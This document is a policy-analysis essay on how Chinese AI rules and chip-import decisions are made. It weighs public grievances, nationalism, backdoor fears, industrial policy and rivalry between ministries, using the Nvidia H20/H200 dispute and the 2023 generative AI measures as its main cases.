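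### Which kind of pressure has the better evidence?

Everyday grievances have a better documented effect on policy than popular nationalism does. The evidence in the rider case includes a clear sequence of events, an unexpected clause, and accounts from people who worked on the draft. Neither DeepSeek nor the dispute over chip exports provides similar evidence that nationalism had an effect.

This does not prove that grievances influence policy more than nationalist opinion does. On AI, nationalists usually want what the leadership already wants, such as self-reliance and a firm answer to Washington, so their influence would be hard to see even if it were large. They might also discourage officials from proposing a compromise at all, which would leave no draft or announcement for researchers to trace. People who complain about delivery times want something that regulators were not already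 planning, so their influence is easier to detect.

Grievances may also be easier for the state to satisfy than nationalist demands. Chinese companies bear most of the cost, and the government can take credit for disciplining them. Punishing an American company to appease nationalists could provoke retaliation from Washington and deprive Chinese firms of technology they need.

Sheehan's method probably makes the public look more influential than it is. He starts with finished rules and works back to their origins, so he finds the outcries that succeeded and misses those that officials ignored or censored. Readers therefore can't tell from his cases how often a viral complaint changes a Chinese AI rule.

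These cases are more informative about what a successful complaint looks like. Each complaint concerned a specific use of technology, blamed a company or an individual user, and did not challenge the party. The time to the first official response ranged from about two months for the face-swapping video to about ten months for the couriers. A forecaster who followed Chinese social media in late 2020 could reasonably have predicted that regulators would act to help couriers within a year, but probably not that the CAC would do so through a regulation on recommendation algorithms.

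## Why did Beijing discourage purchases of American AI chips?

Since July 2025, the Chinese government has repeatedly hindered purchases of chips that China's own AI companies want from Nvidia, the American designer of the most sought-after AI processors. Any of the three domestic pressures could have contributed. Leaders may have worried about appearing weak, citizens may have resented buying a rival's second-rate products, and agencies with different missions may have disagreed. But motives unrelated to domestic pressure, such as fear of espionage, could also explain much of this conduct.

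### From the H20 to the H200

The dispute concerns two Nvidia chips. Nvidia made the H20 for China and reduced its performance to meet American export limits. The H200 is much more powerful, and Chinese chips had not matched it by November 2026.

- 14 July 2025: the Trump administration lifted its restriction on H20 sales, by the dating in Arbiterz's *China Restricts Sales of Nvidia H20 AI Chips*.
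- 15 July 2025: Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told the television channel CNBC that America did not sell China its best, second-best or even third-best chips. He said the idea was to sell enough for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", as TipRanks quotes him.
- Within a week: the CAC gave companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba "window guidance", an informal instruction, to halt new H20 orders on security grounds, according to Notebookcheck.
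- 31 July 2025: the CAC summoned Nvidia over the H20's security, as reported by Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*.
- October 2025: the Financial Times reported that customs officers had stepped up checks on chip shipments at major ports.
- December 2025: Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, with the US government taking 25 per cent of each sale.
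- January 2026: Washington began reviewing H200 licences individually. Reuters reported that Chinese customs had told agents the chip could not enter.
- May 2026: Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, but none had received any.
- July 2026: Beijing planned to let selected companies buy limited numbers, according to Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*
- August 2026: ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).
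- 17 November 2026: Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China.

Beijing attached tight conditions to the purchases it approved in 2026. The NDRC had to approve every purchase, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Washington had reportedly licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but Chinese regulators wanted most of them kept off the mainland and steered buyers towards Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

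About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by early November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Mainland companies clearly still wanted them. On the unofficial market, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. The halt may reflect Beijing's refusals, but it is not evidence of a new Chinese ban.

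### Offence and public anger

Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips* cites a Financial Times report that Chinese officials found Lutnick's remarks "insulting". The CAC, NDRC and MIIT then pushed companies harder to use Chinese chips. If offence was the main reason, the guidance should have come after the remarks and eased once the insult faded or Washington offered something better.

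Washington reopened H20 sales only a day before Lutnick spoke, and the guidance followed within a week of his remarks. Chinese regulators had little to discourage while the United States was blocking the chip, so they might have issued the same guidance in late July even without the interview. According to Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders*, China had been trying to move away from foreign chips for several years. Beijing also restricted the H200, a far better chip than the H20 Lutnick had belittled. Offence at his remarks may explain the speed of the response in July 2025, but it hardly explains why hundreds of thousands of H200s were waiting in Hong Kong sixteen months later.

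Lutnick said on television that Washington was selling the chips to make Chinese developers dependent on them. That gave Chinese officials good reason to limit purchases, even if the remarks didn't offend them.

Many outlets repeated the story about the insult, but they relied on a single Financial Times report, which cited unnamed people. Those people may have preferred to blame American rudeness rather than Chinese industrial policy.

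There is little evidence that popular nationalism drove the decision. The reports describe offended officials but mention no public outcry before the guidance. The guidance was also private, which made it a poor way to satisfy an angry public. The summons was public and may have pleased nationalists, but by then the CAC had already told companies to stop ordering. Most respondents to the Carter Center's poll the following winter saw the United States as a threat, yet Beijing began approving H200 purchases a few months later.

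Audience costs explain the policy even less well, because Beijing had made no public threat or promise about these chips. Its pledge of self-reliance was vague enough that Beijing could relax the restrictions in 2026 without breaking it. Officials may have approved purchases quietly, one company at a time, to avoid criticism at home, but they also handle plenty of uncontroversial business this way.

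### Backdoors and dependence

The CAC's public explanation was that the H20 might contain a backdoor, a hidden means of access that someone could use to track the chips. The worry had some basis, because American legislators had proposed in May 2025 that exported AI chips be required to report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

A government that feared backdoors would probably keep the chips out of sensitive systems first. It would also distrust the H200 until Nvidia changed it or inspectors examined it. But reports of the 2026 approvals mention no inspection or technical change. They describe limits on quantity and a requirement to justify the purchase, neither of which would make a compromised chip safer.

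One condition does fit a security motive. Beijing wanted companies to use H200s for training (building a model) and to prefer Chinese chips for inference (running the finished model for users). If Washington could disable the H200s remotely, interrupting a training run would do less immediate harm than shutting down a service that millions of people use. But if Chinese chips were better suited to inference than to training, Beijing would also divide the work this way to protect domestic chipmakers.

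Beijing's fear of depending on American supply is a better-supported explanation than fear of backdoors. Washington had blocked sales of the H20 and then allowed them, and it could block any later chip, so this fear would remain even if American chips were perfectly secure. Reuters attributes Beijing's limits on the H200 to this fear.

### Making room for Chinese chipmakers

If Beijing wanted to protect Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese chipmakers, it would restrict imports most where domestic chips are good enough and make exceptions where they are not. The 2026 policy closely matches this. Companies had to explain why a Chinese chip would not do, and could use the H200 for the task that most needed it. The Information reported that total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips.

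Chinese chipmakers needed this help because their customers preferred Nvidia. TechRadar reported that Chinese technology companies hesitated to give up Nvidia's products for weaker alternatives. In August 2025, TechCentral.ie's *China puts restrictions on Nvidia following moves by Trump administration* named Huawei and Cambricon as likely beneficiaries of the pressure to cancel H20 orders. The later requirement to justify buying foreign chips is more direct evidence that regulators acted to help them, since the fact that they would benefit does not prove that motive.

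Analysts who spoke to Feng and her colleagues in July 2026 called the limited approvals a "middle-ground solution" that would relieve a shortage of training capacity and give domestic chipmakers time to improve. Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai lawyer who specialises in export controls, told them that Chinese chips were unlikely to make up the shortage soon. On this view, the government kept the same aim but relaxed the restriction when the harm to Chinese AI companies became too great.

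Protecting Chinese chipmakers will look like a less convincing motive if Beijing admits Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards in bulk while still holding back H200s. The RTX Pro 5500 is weaker than the H200, so it probably competes more directly with Chinese products. In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of the cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion.

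Protecting domestic chipmakers and reducing dependence on the United States are different aims, but they lead to nearly the same import policy. The policies might differ if a supplier in a third country offered chips that Washington could not cut off. Beijing would welcome those chips if it were worried only about American leverage, but not if it wanted to protect Huawei.

### Was Beijing bargaining?

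Beijing might also have refused the chips to get something better from Washington. If so, Chinese representatives would probably have asked for something in return, and approvals would probably have followed American concessions.

Trump allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 as a concession after meeting Xi in 2025, and Beijing responded by restricting purchases. It may have been holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, but other evidence suggests that it had different priorities. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes what Chinese contacts requested at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Their most frequent request was for Washington to remove Chinese companies from its sanctions and export-control lists. They also wanted access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips. Permission to buy better Nvidia chips was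 not among their main requests, although people at a conference do not necessarily know the government's negotiating position.

The timing of the first deliveries fits the bargaining explanation somewhat better. They came about a month before a Trump–Xi summit that Graylin and colleagues expected to take place on 24 September, so they could have been a gesture of goodwill. But 10,000 chips per company would have been a small gesture, and a shortage of training capacity would also explain the deliveries.

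Bargaining is easier to document on the American side. At a hearing in July 2026, Representative Gregory Meeks accused Trump of turning export controls into a bargaining chip with China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In June, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department was delaying restrictions on DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to avoid raising tensions.

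### One government or several agencies?

The Financial Times described the CAC, NDRC and MIIT as acting together in 2025, which is evidence against a disagreement between Chinese agencies about the chips. If they had disagreed, companies should have received conflicting instructions, or one agency should have blocked what another had approved. The most prominent agency did change, from the CAC, which cited security, to the NDRC, which approved purchases in 2026. The NDRC might have won a dispute, or the question might have changed from whether a chip was safe to how to manage imports, which is closer to the NDRC's normal work.

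Beijing approved some H200s while keeping most in Hong Kong. This policy could have been a compromise between an agency that wanted better AI models and one that wanted a stronger chip industry, or the choice of a single leader who wanted both, and the outcome alone can't show which.

In Washington, similar disagreements became public quickly. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, had pushed staff to approve H200 sales, sometimes over other agencies' objections. When Kessler's bureau, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issued its chip rule in November 2026, it announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank,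 said he had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

Chinese agencies almost never describe each other's role in a decision this frankly, so the lack of reported conflict over Nvidia is only weak evidence that they agreed. Someone who compared the two governments by their public disagreements would probably overestimate how united China's was, as Jervis's perception of centralisation predicts.

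### What did Americans expect China to do?

Lutnick expected Chinese companies to buy enough H20s to become dependent on American technology, and Nvidia made a similar argument. Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with the Fudan University scholar Cai Cuihong, describes the chip industry's fear that blocked sales would speed up China's development of substitutes. The industry feared it would then lose revenue and influence over technical standards.

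Opponents of the sales also expected China to buy the chips, but thought this would be dangerous. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that selling H200s gives China more high-end computing power than it would otherwise have, and so helps it develop better AI models. Both sides assumed that Chinese companies would be free to buy what Washington allowed.

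These were reasons for a policy, not forecasts of how many chips China would import by a given date. Nvidia's bet on Chinese demand was easier to test. By August 2026 it reportedly held about 500,000 H200s that it had built largely for Chinese customers. Its then chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero.

Lutnick and Nvidia were right about what Chinese companies wanted but underestimated the government's willingness to overrule them. Their mistake was almost the opposite of the perception of centralisation, the tendency to see another country as more centrally controlled than it is. A forecaster who treated China as a single actor pursuing self-reliance would have predicted the refusals better than one who studied only the companies' demand for chips. To predict the limited approvals of 2026, the same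 forecaster would also have needed to know how short of computing power Chinese AI developers were.

Some commentators then overestimated how far Chinese chips had displaced Nvidia's. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) argued in August 2026 that it was already too late for Nvidia because Chinese chips had taken over the market. Two months later, buyers were paying triple the previous year's price for an H200 server. Chinese chipmakers may have won most official orders, but they had not replaced Nvidia for many customers.

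### Renting chips abroad

Beijing's restrictions did less harm to Chinese AI companies because many could use American chips in other countries. A developer in Beijing can rent time in a Malaysian data centre, send its data there over the internet and download the trained model, without the chips entering China. For nearly twenty years American regulators had not treated the sale of cloud computing as an export, according to Mondaq. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to close this gap, which Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* calls the perceived "cloud loophole".

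Practitioners at the Shanghai conference told Graylin that training the most advanced Chinese models still depended largely on Blackwell-class chips, which companies accessed through offshore partners. They considered Huawei's chips about two generations behind the leading ones. Adapting models to Chinese chips also took up engineers' time.

The best-known case involves Moonshot, the Chinese company that released the Kimi K3 model in July 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of obtaining servers with GB300 chips, part of the Blackwell line, and of using such chips in Thailand, probably for training. Kratsios said this broke American export rules, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment.

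Chinese companies may also have bought Blackwell chips through foreign subsidiaries. In July 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga complained to Kessler that recent guidance seemed to let these companies keep chips obtained through smuggling or loopholes. Kessler replied that companies without a licence should report the violation.

The American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers rented computing directly. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips for any data centre, anywhere, that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the location of the ultimate parent company also matters, so computing power provided to a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance would count.

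The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, giving it a total processing performance (TPP) of roughly 15,800. The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 760 H200s, less than a tenth of what ByteDance received in August. An operator cannot avoid it by splitting the work between buildings, because the rule adds up the computing power of data centres that are linked to work as one.

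Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Companies headquartered in America are exempt from that requirement if the exporters report the shipments. The rule also exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, so ByteDance could keep renting chips to recommend videos but lose access to those that train its models.

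Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from about six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is a worst-case estimate. The government can still grant licences, and some suppliers may evade the rule.

### What Beijing does next

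Overseas computing made it easier for Beijing to refuse the H200. It could reserve much of the mainland market for Chinese chips while China's best AI developers trained models on American chips abroad. If the new rule works, refusing imports will do China more harm, and the explanations lead to different predictions about what Beijing will do.

| Main reason for the restrictions | Likely policy on H200 imports in 2027 |
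|---|---|
| Protecting chipmakers without crippling AI developers | More approvals for training, but still few for inference |
| Offence or nationalist anger | Fewer approvals, since buying after a new American restriction could look like submission |
| Fear of backdoors | No change until inspectors are satisfied or Nvidia alters the chip |
| Bargaining with Washington | Approvals in exchange for a concession, such as removing companies from an export-control list |
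| Disagreement between agencies | Conflicting instructions, or delays that no agency explains |

Nvidia's halt makes the result of this test harder to interpret, because imports could stay low even if Beijing wanted more chips. Beijing's handling of the chips already in Hong Kong would help show what it wants, since it could admit some of them fairly quickly. If it approved chips for training, that would favour the first explanation, especially if Washington had offered nothing in return.

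Beijing's policy of building up Chinese chipmakers and reducing dependence on the United States best explains the evidence so far, including the restrictions on both chips, the preference for Chinese products in inference and the limited exceptions. Lutnick's remarks may have brought the first guidance forward by days or weeks. There is almost no evidence that popular nationalism or audience costs changed the policy.

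Bureaucratic competition is harder to judge. If the NDRC persuaded a reluctant CAC to allow the H200, they probably argued in private meetings, and the companies would have seen only the resulting approvals. Outsiders can't yet tell whether the agencies compromised or a leader was balancing two aims. Minutes of those meetings, or testimony like that of the advisers who worked on the algorithm rules, could settle the question.

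## How does rivalry between ministries shape Chinese AI rules?

Bureaucratic competition is easier to study in AI rules than in chip imports, because the CAC usually publishes a draft for comment. Anyone can then compare the draft with the final text and see which agencies signed it. If the changes suit an agency that joined late, that agency may have bargained for them. But critics could also have persuaded officials to make the same changes, or the top leadership could have wanted something different.

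### Policy as a bargain

In *Essence of Decision* (1971), the political scientist Graham Allison compared three explanations of the Cuban missile crisis. The first treated each government as a single actor that weighed its options and chose the best. The second emphasised routine, since large organisations mostly do what they have already planned and practised, even when their leaders would prefer something else. The third, which became the best known, treated policy as the outcome of bargaining between officials.

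On this account, an official's post affects what he worries about and what he wants. Officials also have different sources of influence, such as control of information or access to the president. They argue and form alliances, and the resulting policy may be one that none of them would have chosen alone. Applied to AI, the theory suggests that the CAC will defend controls on content, the NDRC will defend investment, and a rule that both must sign will contain something for each.

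Stephen Krasner, another political scientist, objected in 1972 that the US president appoints the officials who bargain and decides which of them take part, so the outcome depends heavily on him. The objection applies at least as strongly in China, where no independent legislature can reject Xi's choices.

In *Policy Making in China* (1988), a study of the energy industry, Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg found that authority was fragmented below the very top. A ministry could not give binding orders to another ministry or to a province, because they all had the same rank. Agencies therefore had to bargain. Large projects moved forward only when enough agencies agreed, and one determined opponent could delay a project for years. Officials argued for decades over the Three Gorges Dam, which promised flood control and electricity but would drown towns upstream.

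This view became known as fragmented authoritarianism. Top leaders can still impose a decision, but they have time to settle only a few of the disputes below them. The model may not fully fit AI rules, because Lieberthal and Oksenberg studied projects in which agencies bargained over money and construction. Control of what people read matters more to the party's hold on power, so officials may have less freedom to bargain over it.

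Andrew Mertha extended the model to people outside the responsible agencies in *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0* (2009). He studied disputes over dams in which journalists, campaigners and officials from other departments sometimes changed the result. In 2003, the authorities dropped plans for a dam near the ancient irrigation works at Dujiangyan after heritage officials and the press opposed it. Outsiders did best when they found allies within the state and avoided challenging the party, much as the delivery riders' supporters did with the algorithm rules.

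### The 2023 generative AI rules

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, five days after Chinese regulators finished their rules on deep synthesis. Those rules technically covered most generative AI, but the regulators had written them with faked images and voices in mind. According to legal scholar Angela Zhang's *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the authorities had told Tencent and Ant Group by February 2023 not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms.

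The CAC published its draft on 11 April. *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023) would have required everything a chatbot generated to be "true and accurate", and its developer to guarantee the veracity, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of the training data. No company could meet this standard, since language models learn from billions of web pages and sometimes invent facts.

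The CAC accepted comments until 10 May. Baidu had a particular interest in softening the draft because it had released a limited version of its chatbot, Ernie Bot, only a month earlier. Sun and Zeng, in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, report that industry representatives and lawyers doubted whether anyone could verify data collected from the open internet. Many small companies built their products on open-source models whose original developers had never fully disclosed the training data, so these companies could not have described that data to regulators.

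The final text appeared in July under the title "Interim Measures". It was much milder.

| Subject | April draft | July measures |
|---|---|---|
| Generated content | "shall be true and accurate" | Take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
| Training data | "ensure the data's veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" | Take effective measures to improve these qualities |
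| Prohibited output | Retrain the model "within three months" to prevent a repeat | No fixed deadline |
| Security assessment | All generative AI services for the public | Only services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Profiling users from what they type | Banned | Ban removed |
| Users who misbehave | Suspend or end their service | May warn them or limit some functions instead |

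Angela Zhang describes the change in the duty of accuracy as a move towards a negligence standard. If a chatbot invented a court case, the false answer would itself have broken the draft rule, but under the final measures a company that had taken reasonable precautions would have a good defence.

The July text also exempts organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Angela Zhang considers this a major concession because it frees universities, laboratories and many business products from the rules. But before the final text came out, Sun and Zeng had argued that a widely used English translation of the draft was misleading, and that the Chinese original already covered only services for the public. If they are right, some of what foreigners saw as a retreat only clarified the draft.

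The CAC kept the controls that mattered most to it. Companies still had to uphold "core socialist values" and keep banned political content out of their products, and services that could influence public opinion still had to register with the CAC and pass its assessment. The final text also gained provisions on sharing data and computing power, which were closer to the work of the NDRC, then already building a national computing network. The result looks like the kind of bargain Allison described, with political controls for the CAC and infrastructure for the economic planners.

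Angela Zhang infers that the final text was a compromise after "intense negotiations" between the CAC and other authorities, and that the supporters of AI development had become the stronger side. This is plausible, but no participant seems to have described those negotiations in public.

At least one change is easier to trace. Seven Chinese scholars had proposed limiting the security assessment to services that could influence public opinion, and the July text adopted that limit. Mertha's version of fragmented authoritarianism fits this case better than a model confined to ministries. The case does not show whether the scholars persuaded the CAC directly or gave another agency an argument to use against it.

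### How much does the order of signatures reveal?

The CAC signed the final measures first and the NDRC second, ahead of the Ministry of Education, MOST, MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the broadcasting regulator. Carnegie treats the NDRC's second place as evidence that the NDRC had begun to challenge the CAC's dominance.

The order in which agencies sign a rule affects budgets and careers, and it also suggests who will control the rule. The first signatory has usually drafted the rule and will do the most to interpret and enforce it. Any other agency can ask for changes before it agrees to sign.

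But the NDRC's second place may be a matter of protocol. After the CAC, the names on the generative AI measures follow the State Council's standard list of departments, which puts the NDRC ahead of the ministries of education, science, industry and public security. The signatures on the earlier rules follow the same list. The NDRC would therefore probably have come second on any rule it signed with the CAC and those ministries, however little it contributed.

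The NDRC's signature is better evidence in itself, because the NDRC had not signed the recommendation algorithm rules or the deep synthesis rules. But MOST was also a new signatory, and few people would conclude that its power was rising.

Outsiders may learn more from lists that depart from the standard order. When Chinese and American officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, China's account of the meeting listed MOST directly after the foreign ministry and ahead of the NDRC and the CAC. By then MOST had lost much of its role in domestic AI rules. A ministry can evidently matter in international talks about science while having little influence over domestic rules on what chatbots may say.

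### From MOST to the CAC to the NDRC

The CAC had overtaken MOST when the government began to write binding rules, but it then lost some authority itself. In March 2023, a month before the CAC published the generative AI draft, the legislature approved a new data bureau within the NDRC. The bureau was expected to take over some of the CAC's responsibilities for data infrastructure, according to Covington's *Spotlight Series on Global AI Policy* (2024).

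According to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, the CAC had concentrated on restricting how companies used data, while the new bureau was supposed to make data more useful to the economy. The bureau's first director came from the CAC, perhaps as a political compromise. The timing is the only evidence that the CAC wrote the strict April draft to regain lost influence. The CAC issued that draft alone, but it had done the same with its earlier AI drafts.

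After ChatGPT appeared, the top leadership apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the ministries, though the government never announced this role. Sheehan has heard that one of the NDRC's vice-chairs leads a working group on AI, but he could not confirm it, and he does not know how well the coordination works. The NDRC also leads the AI+ initiative, the State Council's plan to spread AI through the economy. The NDRC's former head, He Lifeng, is now a vice premier and runs the office of the party's commission on economic affairs.

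MOST also changed in 2023, when it became the office of the Central Science and Technology Commission. People there now compare it to the White House science office, and it spends more time advising leaders and less time regulating. It had campaigned for compulsory ethics reviews of sensitive research, including AI, but when the government put these into a final regulation in 2025, MIIT took the lead.

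The CAC remains the main author and enforcer of binding AI rules, and it answers to a party commission chaired by Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff. Over the past two years, its staff and the standards bodies beneath it have extended their work from political content to psychological harm, cyberattacks and the risks of AI agents. By mid-2026 the CAC handled regulation while the NDRC handled coordination. This is as much a division of labour as a victory for either agency, although Sheehan warns that outsiders' accounts of Chinese turf wars are partly informed speculation.

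The clearest report of bureaucratic rivalry concerns China's plans for an AI safety institute. In 2024 China wanted to join an international network of such institutes, which several governments had set up to test advanced models. Foreign contacts told Chinese officials that they would need their own institute even to be considered. According to Sheehan's sources, parts of the bureaucracy competed over who would own it. The government eventually chose an association of existing organisations, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in Paris in February 2025. It reportedly sits under the NDRC, though it isn't formally part of the government.

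An association let several organisations take part without giving up staff or authority, the sort of result that fragmented authoritarianism predicts. It may also have been the quickest way to have something ready for foreign visitors. Either way, a foreign analyst who assumed that China's leaders would copy the British or American institute because they wanted to join the network would have been wrong about the form.

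### The security ministry enters the discussion

In a September 2026 article, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). He warned that hostile forces were using generative AI to spread political rumours cheaply, that AI made software weaknesses easier to find, and that foreign intelligence agencies were using it to collect sensitive data. He also complained that some Chinese users were putting confidential information into foreign AI products.

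Chen proposed stronger security reviews, a platform to monitor risks, closer coordination between departments, and faster work on laws covering AI research, development and use. Most of these measures would give security agencies more to do. Allison's theory would explain why a security minister proposed them, but so would the common-sense view that AI has become better at hacking.

The article appeared in a CAC magazine. If the two agencies were fighting over the subject, the CAC would have had little reason to publish it. They may be allies who want tighter control than the NDRC does. Yet Chen also supported AI development, and the NDRC has promised to monitor risks, so their public statements differ mostly in emphasis. The proposal shows that the security ministry wants a larger role in AI policy, but not that it has gained one.

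### Did other rules soften too?

If involving more agencies generally made rules milder, final texts should usually be milder than the CAC's drafts. Five sets of rules allow a rough comparison.

| Rules | Draft | Final | Change from draft to final | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | August 2021 | December 2021 | Somewhat stricter, with new duties on fake news and older users | CAC, MIIT, public security, market regulator |
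| Deep synthesis | January 2022 | November 2022 | Mostly unchanged, but slightly softer because the fixed fines disappeared | CAC, MIIT, public security |
| Generative AI | April 2023 | July 2023 | Much softer | CAC, NDRC, education, MOST, MIIT, public security, broadcasting |
| Content labelling | September 2024 | March 2025 | Largely unchanged | CAC, MIIT, public security, broadcasting |
| Human-like AI services | December 2025 | April 2026 | Mixed, with stricter limits for children and looser ones for older users | CAC and four other agencies |

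These verdicts are based on comparing the main duties and penalties, which another reader could weigh differently. But only the generative AI rules clearly became softer. They also had the most signatories, including the NDRC, as the rivalry explanation would predict. However, one case is weak evidence of a pattern, and the NDRC joined in the same year the economy slumped.

MIIT signed the first four sets of rules, and its interest in helping Chinese technology companies grow was as strong in 2021 as in 2023. Yet the recommendation algorithm rules became stricter between draft and signature, while the generative AI rules became milder. MIIT's interests alone can't explain both results. Its influence may have varied, or it may have pressed its case only when it thought the leadership would listen.

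The rules on human-like AI show that growth agencies do not always get their way. The December draft would have allowed children to use companion chatbots with a guardian's consent. According to *Love, Simulated* (Roeingh, 2026), the final text forbids companies to offer minors virtual partners or similar close relationships at all. But the draft would also have banned services that imitated an older user's relatives, while the final version calls only for companies to give older users guidance, warnings and help.

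The rules had a large effect on China's market for AI companions, which was estimated at about 50 billion yuan in 2025. When they took effect on 15 July 2026, Alibaba ended the companion service in its Qianwen app and ByteDance began closing the one in Doubao. Tencent had already shut its own. Roeingh notes that observers connect the rules to China's falling birth rate, since officials may worry that virtual partners replace real ones. If so, the leadership had its own reason to accept the commercial loss, and the CAC would not have had to win an argument for the rules.

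### Why is there still no AI law?

A comprehensive AI law would have to settle questions that departmental rules can leave open, such as which agency is in charge when a medical chatbot also handles personal data. It would also be harder to revise. In June 2023 the State Council said it would begin preparing a draft for the legislature. Several sources told Asia Society that a first draft might not appear until late 2024, and none had appeared by November 2026.

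The main reason for the delay seems to be economic. Carnegie describes it as part of the wider effort to help Chinese AI companies after ChatGPT, when officials chose to adjust existing rules instead. In October 2025 the legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article commits the state to supporting AI innovation while strengthening ethics and safety supervision, but Legal 500 points out that it creates no detailed duties for companies. Chambers describes a similar turn away from a separate AI law towards promoting the industry's healthy development within the existing legal system.

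Officials also had a practical argument for waiting, which Zhi Zhenfeng used to support regulating separate fields first. In *Progressive AI regulation* (2026), Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar who took part in the debate over the 2023 rules, defends the same approach. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* gives a less favourable account, in which the state often tolerates uncertainty until problems become highly visible, then makes sharp changes that can frighten investors.

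Rivalry between agencies could have added to the delay. Agencies have more reason to fight over a law than over an interim measure, because a law might fix their powers for many years. Lieberthal and Oksenberg would expect agencies that feared losing authority to prefer no law to one that weakened them. But no report identifies an agency that blocked the bill, and the economic and practical reasons would be enough to explain the delay on their own.

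Forecasters who took the legislature's wording literally in 2026 would have correctly predicted that it would pass other laws before one on AI. In March the chairman of its Standing Committee, Zhao Leji, listed several laws it planned to formulate that year, including laws on cross-border corruption and on public-interest lawsuits by prosecutors. He promised only more research on AI, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026). On 6 November the Standing Committee passed both of those laws, along with laws on water and Antarctica, but no AI law.

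The executive side of the government has sounded more eager. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reports that in May, besides the comprehensive law, the State Council promised faster work on rules for data, computing power, algorithms and supply-chain security. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the NDRC, said the law would provide the main framework and separate legislation would cover data, algorithms and important uses of AI. Scholars are also competing to influence the text. Caixin reported in October that a group at Zhejiang University had released its own proposed version.

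The NDRC's support for the law suggests that the ministries don't simply divide into a growth agency that resists regulation and control agencies that demand it. A law could help the NDRC by making its unannounced coordinating role official, or by requiring other agencies to consider the economy before they restrict AI. Chen Yixin also wants faster legislation, presumably with more emphasis on security. The NDRC and Chen's ministry could therefore agree that China needs an AI law and still spend years arguing over its contents.

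### Rival agencies or one change of mind?

A change in the leadership's priorities would explain the 2023 rules more simply than rivalry between ministries does. In 2021 the economy had recovered strongly from the pandemic, and the leadership wanted to bring technology companies under control. Growth then fell to 3.1 per cent in 2022, and by the middle of 2023 youth unemployment had reached 21.3 per cent and American chip controls threatened the AI industry. The leadership decided that it needed growth, and the agencies wrote milder rules because their superiors wanted them.

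The CAC's conduct outside AI supports this explanation. Later in 2023 it proposed easing its own controls on data that companies send abroad, which suggests that the whole government was changing direction. Even the NDRC's new role in AI policy fits, since the leadership apparently assigned it. Krasner's objection to Allison applies here. If Xi and his colleagues brought in the NDRC because they wanted more growth, then the NDRC was partly carrying out their wishes when it influenced the final text.

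The April draft is harder to reconcile with a single change of mind by the leadership. ChatGPT, the chip controls and the protests against pandemic lockdowns had all happened by the end of 2022. An agency that simply followed the leadership's new priorities would not have published requirements the following April that were severe enough to cripple the industry.

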